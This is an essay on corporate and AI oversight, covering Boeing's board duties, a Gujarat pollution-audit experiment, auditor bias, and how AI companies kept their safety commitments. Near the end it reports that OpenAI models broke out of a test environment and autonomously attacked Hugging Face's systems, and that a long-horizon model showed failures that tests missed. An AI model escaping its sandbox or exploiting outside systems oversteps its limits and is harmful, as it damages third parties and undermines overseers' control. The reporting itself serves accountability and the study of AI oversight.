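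The directors first discussed the Lion Air crash in an optional telephone call more than three weeks later. David Calhoun, then the lead director, later told journalists that the board had met very soon after the crash and had considered grounding the plane. The Court of Chancery took these statements to be false and read them as a sign that the directors knew what they should have done. The directors disputed this in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, objecting that the court had seen only a partial record, without complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks.

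The parties settled in November 2021, so neither account was tested at trial. Under the terms set out in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), Boeing received $237.5 million from the directors' insurers. The company also committed to a board committee on aerospace safety, a safety organisation reporting to that committee and to the chief engineer, and at least three directors with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety. It agreed to keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate.

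### The duty to be informed

Delaware judges once required directors to do very little monitoring. In 1963 the state's supreme court held that directors need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing unless they had grounds for suspicion. William Allen, the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen 1996), read that holding narrowly. Caremark, a health company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it gave doctors kickbacks for referring patients. Allen reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without timely information, so directors must try in good faith to make sure a system exists to report it.

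Yet Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders almost nothing, because he thought their claims were extremely weak. Caremark's board had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and a report from Price Waterhouse, which had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. Allen wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make directors liable. He accepted that the test was demanding and thought it probably helped shareholders, since capable people might refuse to serve as directors if every disaster could bankrupt them.

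The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test in 2006 and classed a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness, so shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. Companies can, and usually do, exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they can't do so for disloyalty. Shareholders must also plead specific facts before they can question anyone under oath, even though the best evidence is in the company's own files.

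For two decades such suits almost always failed. Strine (2019) allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had an outbreak of listeria that killed three people in 2015. Its managers had received ten positive tests for the bacteria in 2014 alone. The board's minutes for that year mention food sanitation once, when an executive said that an outside audit "went well". Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no regular time for the board to discuss it and no rule about what managers must report. The directors answered that the company followed government food regulations and had safety manuals and audits. Leo Strine, the chief justice, replied that these guided managers but did nothing to inform the board. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold almost only ice cream, and said the directors had to make some effort to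 monitor it. Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing two years later.

Under *Marchand*, directors must try to monitor the company's central risk, but how well they do it is largely left to them. A board with no system for hearing about that risk may face a trial, while one with a committee, an agenda item and a stack of reports will usually win, even if the system missed what mattered. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* finds that courts have become more receptive to these claims in recent years, but they are still very hard to win because plaintiffs must show bad faith.

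Directors owe this duty to the company. Shareholders sue on its behalf, and any damages go to it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery acknowledged that this might seem callous given the families' losses, but said that corporate law recognises "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders". Passengers benefit only indirectly, because crashes cost the company money. If a danger harms outsiders but never leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales for the company, shareholders have nothing to sue over. The courts also separate legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide freedom to take lawful risks. The duty is therefore strongest in industries with detailed safety rules, such as food and aviation, and weakest in those with few.

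### Do independent directors help?

Before the crashes, nearly all of Boeing's directors counted as independent, meaning they did not work for the company and had no significant business with it. Reformers have long favoured such boards because they expect outsiders to challenge a chief executive more readily than subordinates would. If they are right, companies with more independent boards should get better results.

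The best-known large study of board independence, *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, covered 934 of the largest US companies. It scored each board by its share of independent directors minus its share of insiders, then compared the scores with profitability, growth and stock returns over about a decade. Companies in trouble tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did no better afterwards. A 1998 review by Dan Dalton and colleagues had pooled 54 earlier studies and found almost no relationship between the make-up of boards and financial results. Later work by Bhagat and Brian Bolton, however, found that board independence had a negative relationship with operating performance before 2002 and a positive one afterwards, when new US rules had strengthened the role of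 independent directors.

These are correlations, and if struggling companies add independent directors, independence will look harmful. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas avoided much of this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying a change that companies did not choose. After 2002, law and stock exchange rules forced some companies to appoint more outsiders, while others already had enough. The effect depended on how easily an outsider could learn about the business, which they judged partly by how many stock analysts followed the company and how well those analysts predicted its earnings. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about.

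All of this research measures financial results, and a company can be profitable for years while a safety problem grows. But the information problem is probably worse for safety than for finance. A director can check profits against audited accounts, share prices and analysts' forecasts. Before October 2018, a Boeing director could not have learned from any outside source how MCAS behaved when a sensor failed. The directors depended on people several layers below them for that information. OpenAI's board-level safety committee depends on the company's staff in much the same way.

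### The door plug and the expert panel

By 2022 Boeing's board had most of the safety oversight it had previously lacked. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. Then, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The two seats beside the hole were empty, seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

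The panel was missing four bolts because Boeing's workers had not put them back after opening it to replace defective rivets. The plane's body had arrived with those rivets from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing such a panel. The workers closed it without a quality inspection and left no record of having opened it.

The directors had heard about each of these weaknesses in general terms. Management had told them about an inexperienced workforce, defects in Spirit's products and the resulting rework, and workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. The 2023 compliance report said that this last problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not produced meaningful improvement. These warnings are easy to connect to the accident in hindsight, but the directors saw them among hundreds of other items,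 nearly all with a corrective plan attached. The shareholders' partial list of the warnings took up 95 pages.

A board can receive regular reports that leave out what workers know. In February 2024 an expert panel commissioned by Congress, which had done most of its work before the door plug blew off, published findings based on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had several systems for reporting concerns, and employees were unsure which to use and when. Some employees doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that they would be safe from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the delegated reviewers to shield them from interference, but the panel thought managers could still use pay and furlough decisions to punish them.

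Management's updates to the directors covered Speak Up, Boeing's main reporting channel, among other subjects. In December 2023, management told them that employees had filed fewer reports than the year before. Research on internal hotlines suggests that more reports are often the healthier sign, so a director who took the drop as good news could have been mistaken. In its interviews, the panel heard why people might keep quiet, which a count of reports could not show.

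### The legal aftermath to 2026

The FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and audited Boeing and Spirit, finding 97 alleged failures to comply with its requirements. Federal accident investigators concluded in June 2025 that the missing bolts reflected "systemic nonconformance issues". Shareholders sued the directors again, and the case went to the judge who had ruled against the board in 2021.

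This time Zurn sided with the directors. Her ruling of 13 August 2026 describes a board that received many reports and managers who kept working on the problems. In her view, most of the red flags the shareholders cited were "yellow flags" about general risks, and many had no connection with the missing bolts. She also worried that a different ruling would discourage thorough reporting, because every report to a board could later serve as proof of disloyalty. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm defended the directors, emphasise that she dismissed the claims in full and with prejudice, meaning that the shareholders cannot file them again.

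Her concern about incentives is sound but incomplete. After 2021 a board could face liability for having no system, but after 2026 it is fairly safe from liability if it has one, even one that works as badly as Boeing's did in 2023. Courts push directors to ask for information but do little to make anyone check that it is complete. Checking would require someone with access to the factory floor and no reason to please the managers there.

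Prosecutors had more power over Boeing but also struggled to use it. In January 2021 the company settled a criminal charge over the FAA's evaluation of the MAX. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation and to strengthen its compliance programme, and it would avoid a conviction if it kept the agreement. After the door-plug accident the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected that deal, pointing out that the government had already monitored Boeing for three years. In May 2025 the two sides instead signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the crash victims' families, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. The only person to stand trial, a former Boeing test pilot accused of misleading the FAA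 about MCAS, was acquitted in 2022. A separate suit by investors who accuse Boeing of misleading them was still pending in August 2026.

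## A field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, let four economists change who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories. Factories were randomly assigned to the new arrangement, which makes the evidence stronger than the records of NASA and Boeing, which investigators examined closely only after people had died. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the auditors' reports with a second visitor's measurements and examines whether the factories polluted less.

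### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. This auditee-pays model is also the norm for auditing company accounts.

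The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information.

Many auditors were also paid too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000. The Board distrusted the audits and barely read them. Factory owners then went to court to have the requirement scrapped on the grounds that the Board was ignoring the results, but they lost.

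### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 in a treatment group and 240 in a control group, which kept the old system.

Plants in the treatment group could no longer pick an auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of a real audit and leave a small profit. They also introduced back-checks to test whether auditors reported truthfully. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where the next one would be.

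In the first year, auditors faced no stated consequence for a bad back-check. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without telling the auditors beforehand, so the researchers could compare the two groups directly.

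### What the auditors reported

The old system did worst on particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas. Auditors at control plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which made plants look legal but not suspiciously clean. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean plants, probably because making up an unremarkable number costs less than documenting a low one.

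| Readings late in the second year | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Particulates: just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

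The share of false "compliant" readings, measured as the gap between the auditors' figure and the back-checkers', fell by about four-fifths. (Some of the percentages for all pollutants are sums of the paper's regression estimates.) Some false reporting continued after the reform, since auditors at plants in the treatment group still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit.

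Part of the gap at control plants may have reflected a real difference in pollution between visits. Auditors booked their visits, so a plant could run its filters harder that day, whereas back-checkers came without warning. But auditors booked visits in both groups, so this can't explain why the gap shrank in only one.

The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them, so the difference between the groups is hard to explain by the new terms attracting more honest firms. Nine firms worked in both the treatment and control groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. A given firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit at treatment plants than at control plants. A firm could send different teams to different plants, so this does not quite compare the same people.

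### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average reading in the back-checks was 191.

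Average readings were so far above the limit that a plant could cut its pollution a great deal and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

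The Board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. A plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit faced a closure warning or a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases, while a plant above ten times the limit faced one in more than 70%. Once the reports became believable, the worst polluters were therefore most at risk of these penalties. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

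### Which of the changes mattered

The treatment group got all the changes together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so there are only hints about their individual effects. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling through the first year. That fits the idea that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed that January. There is also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made auditors at control plants more accurate.

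The changes also depend on each other. An invented example shows how. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client. The client renews the contract 90% of the time after a clean report and 40% of the time after an adverse one. An honest adverse report then costs the auditor 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 in expected fees for the next year alone. Making up the figures also saves $20,000 of fieldwork, so a false report is worth $70,000. Telling the truth pays only if:

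chance of exposure × penalty > (fall in the chance of renewal × yearly fee) + cost of measuring

If a back-check follows 20% of reports and always exposes a false one, the penalty has to exceed $70,000 ÷ 0.20 = $350,000.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Penalty needed with 20% exposed | Penalty needed with 5% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor; only next year's fee counts | $70,000 | $350,000 | $1,400,000 |
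| Client chooses the auditor; renewal is worth five years of fees | $270,000 | $1,350,000 | $5,400,000 |
| Auditor assigned at random for a fixed fee | $20,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Under random assignment, an adverse report no longer loses the auditor future work. The auditor could still skip the fieldwork and keep the money, so back-checks are also needed. Without random assignment, back-checks would need a much larger penalty behind them. Gujarat's old rules did have a severe penalty, loss of certification, but auditors had almost no chance of being caught, so it did little to deter them. Factories can bring back the conflict of interest by offering bribes, although they must offer more as the chance of exposure rises.

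### Auditors who mean to be honest

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the report is false. Many in Gujarat probably did, but motivated blindness can also lead an auditor to favour a client without realising it. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than corruption does. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, and the pressures on that judgement favour the client. An adverse report immediately hurts a client the auditor knows, while a lenient one may hurt strangers years later. Small concessions also build up, because an auditor who objects this year may have to admit that last year's approval was wrong. NASA's engineers had a similar problem each time they approved another flight with damaged O-rings.

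Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 professional auditors. Each read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29% of the company's accounts and the second 21%. The difference is modest and barely statistically significant, but the client was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm destroyed by a scandal over its own audits.

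A second experiment looked at what people privately believed. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then gave the experimenters a confidential valuation, with a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's. The experts valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When asked how far their role had swayed them, the two groups reported shifts totaling about $1 million. The bias persisted among advisers paid a flat fee, and the way advisers were paid made no detectable difference to their private valuations, although with only 56 advisers the study could have missed a moderate effect.

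If this is right, a fixed fee is not enough while the auditor still feels they are working for the client. Penalties also don't deter people who sincerely believe their own reports. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to remove the conflicts of interest instead of improving training or strengthening sanctions. The Gujarat experiment can't settle whether they were right about sanctions, because it removed the conflict and added monitoring at the same time. A back-check is useful either way because it tests the reported number, so it can catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

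### Andersen, Enron and the US audit regulator

Arthur Andersen, who founded the accounting firm of the same name, once said he would not approve a client's books for all the money in Chicago. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe how the firm changed after him. Its internal ethics group lost influence to its salesmen, and new recruits learned that the firm was a "business partner" to its clients. One client was Enron, an energy company that paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Nobody can say how much of the firm's leniency was deliberate and how much was self-deception.

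Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate auditors. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. The law also restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The law raised the chance of exposure and the penalty in the calculation above, but companies could still choose, pay and replace their auditors. The board's inspections are a weaker test than a back-check because inspectors mostly review an auditor's files and do not repeat the audit.

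### Gujarat's reform and India's new rules

Gujarat revised its audit scheme in January 2015. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, the new features included random allocation of auditors, a preset fee and rechecking by academic experts. 3ie adds that the reform was easier because factories, auditors and officials already agreed that the old system did not work. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to. The company being audited can therefore pay for the audit without being able to shop for a lenient auditor.

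India's national rules of 2025 are less clear on this point. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* describes random assignment, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. It also reports that 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant, and better audits will do little if nobody at the boards has time to act on them.

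### What carries over to AI

A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same chimney as the auditor and compare the result with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Tests of AI models seldom allow such a clear comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors use different scoring methods, disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often never state what would make a model fail. Small differences in the set-up or the version of the model can change a result substantially, so if a second evaluator gets a different answer, the first can plausibly blame the method.

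This weakens deterrence even if back-checks are common. If 20% of an AI evaluator's reports were re-tested, but only one re-test in ten could prove a report false, the chance of exposure would be 2%. The penalty in the first row of the table above would then have to rise from $350,000 to $3.5 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluation group. Vague standards also leave more room for sincere bias. The accountants who favoured their imaginary client were judging cases that the rules left open.

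Some parts of a company's safety work are easier to check twice. A second auditor could confirm whether the company tested the released model in the way it described, or count how many employees can copy the model's files. These checks require companies to make specific claims, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims were mostly too vague to verify.

AI evaluators face a version of the renewal problem. Many are nonprofits that rely partly on donations, but they can't test an unreleased model without its developer's permission, and a developer could respond to a harsh report by denying them access to the next model. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not fix this. Whoever chooses and pays them, they would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

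Random assignment would also be harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and each visit took about a day of work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI, and the organisations they work for tend to concentrate on one kind of risk, such as deception or biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need a long time to learn the client's business. An AI auditor could serve a fixed term that the company can neither end nor extend.

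Even an accurate AI audit may change little unless somebody is likely to act on it. In Gujarat, truthful reports had the most effect on plants that could expect the Board to cut off their power, and little visible effect on the rest.

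## What AI companies promised and what they did

Outsiders can compare what AI companies promised with what they later did, though more roughly than a back-checker in Gujarat could compare an auditor's report with actual chimney emissions. Most of the promises are voluntary commitments, which are made publicly but not enforced by any law, and a company that breaks one risks little besides its reputation. Whether companies keep these commitments is therefore a fairly direct test of how well stated intentions predict conduct.

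### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models by attacking them as an adversary would (red-teaming), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

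In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the companies had kept their word by turning the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator that the publications showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

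Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied just as widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking or labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 53% |
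| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% is misleading because companies that make no audio or images got the watermarking points automatically. Weight security has two figures because the paper's tables show full marks for Palantir, a data-analysis company, but its text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points.

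A missing point means only that the researchers found no published evidence. A company may have guarded its weights well without saying so, because describing its defences in detail can help a thief. Some scores are also too high, because companies earned points for describing a practice and nobody checked that they followed it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

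This problem affects rewards for reporting flaws least. They are specific and cost little, and a company gains nothing by keeping them secret, because outsiders can't respond to a reward they don't know about. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have had a general scheme without saying that it covered AI, as Salesforce did, but the 34% average is better evidence of broken promises than the lower figure for weights.

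Self-interest seems to explain part of the pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only five reported safety evaluations, which cost money to run and may be less flattering. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies whose staff worry more about AI may behave better, but the gap may also reflect that the big developers publish far more documents, which were all the study could count.

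The study also cannot show that anyone acted differently because of a promise. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state what would count as keeping them, to fit each company's business and to come with public progress reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have already reported on their progress, but each company assessed itself. Anthropic has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions, and OpenAI (2025) published an update on its promises before a summit in Paris.

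### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Also in July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. The promise appeared serious, because researchers need enough chips to run their experiments.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI said in a 2024 letter that it had promised the computing power to AI safety in general, not to that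 team.

One person told Fortune, as Quartz relayed, that OpenAI had never settled whether its pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge and that its total later grew to 250. If the pledge meant 5% a year, OpenAI owed the work 5 units a year, which would have been only 2% of the larger total. That is within the range that the New Yorker reported.

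So it is just possible that OpenAI kept the pledge on the narrowest reading. Few readers of the announcement would have understood it that way, and the refused requests suggest that the company's leaders were not working towards the headline figure. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its chips, and learned of the shortfall only when insiders talked to reporters ten months later.

### What happened to the Preparedness team

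Before the UK's AI summit in 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to study catastrophic risks from its models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides of the dispute accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI added that the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The team's former head moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. In September another researcher was still using the title "RSI Preparedness Lead" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

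Critics see a pattern, since OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team and a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The Next Web also gives the case for the change, which is that warnings can go unread in a central risk team, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers may spot problems sooner and get them fixed. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks.

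The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA because its safety staff depended for money on the programmes they checked. That criticism suggests that moving OpenAI's risk specialists closer to the engineers need not weaken them much if they really answer to Jain for their budgets and careers, but outsiders have no way to find out whether they do. In 2023 OpenAI promised to create a team, and it did, but it did not say how long the team would last or what the team could stop.

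### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its promises were conditional. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

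In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that parts of the plan had not worked. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they mostly had not. Some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company alone. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

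*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes another of Anthropic's reasons. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. In conceding this, Anthropic recognized in its own policy the conditions for what Bazerman and Tenbrunsel call motivated blindness.

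Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. It kept the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. But it turned its commitment to protect model weights from state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the pause, the company promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It grades its own progress on the goals, which it does not regard as "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report only under certain conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met at the time.

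Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. However, from the second version of the policy onwards, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The footnote partly answers the charge of breaking a commitment, but it supports a different complaint, that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firm.

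Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example as an excuse. Even so, they came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. Their reasoning seems right, but it would also justify withdrawing almost any promise that became hard to keep. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, according to the policy's version history.

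### Did OpenAI's models cross its own line?

Anthropic gave up its promise before any model had clearly tested it. OpenAI still had a similar promise when its models may have reached the point where the promise applied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

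OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that counted as Critical in cybersecurity until the company had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

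In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several specialists who thought this met the definition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models qualified on a plain reading, because they had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

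He also pointed out that OpenAI could disagree, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in the breach were severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models were Critical. It promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee, and a technical report.

OpenAI had relied on its framework's wording before. In February 2026, critics accused it of skipping required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The company replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The reply was defensible, but it could hardly apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face, which reportedly operated on their own for days.

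On 7 August OpenAI decided that another model in development, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called the evidence preliminary and separate from the breach. The post did not settle whether the models in the breach had also been Critical. Some training and testing of Astra continued on systems that met new security rules. A significant amount of that work stayed paused, as did OpenAI's largest planned training run.

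OpenAI may have kept its promise to halt development, if the promise is read literally. The framework required it only to have "specified" adequate standards before carrying on, and in the same post OpenAI described stricter standards that it had started to put in place. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided when a model met it and decided which safeguards were enough. Its Safety Advisory Group could still only advise, although a committee of the board oversaw the leaders' decisions. Lawrence Mulloy at NASA was in a comparable position when he imposed a launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters and then waived it himself.

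OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were hypothetical. The planned changes are mostly stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover all of training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their case for safety before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. The company was then still working on a framework to put this into practice. Updating old rules after an accident is sensible, but OpenAI was rewriting the rule while outsiders were asking whether it had followed it.

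### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is also the best evidence that an AI company will make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case, in which staff tried out a model that could work on hard problems for long periods. They saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended their access while it developed better tests.

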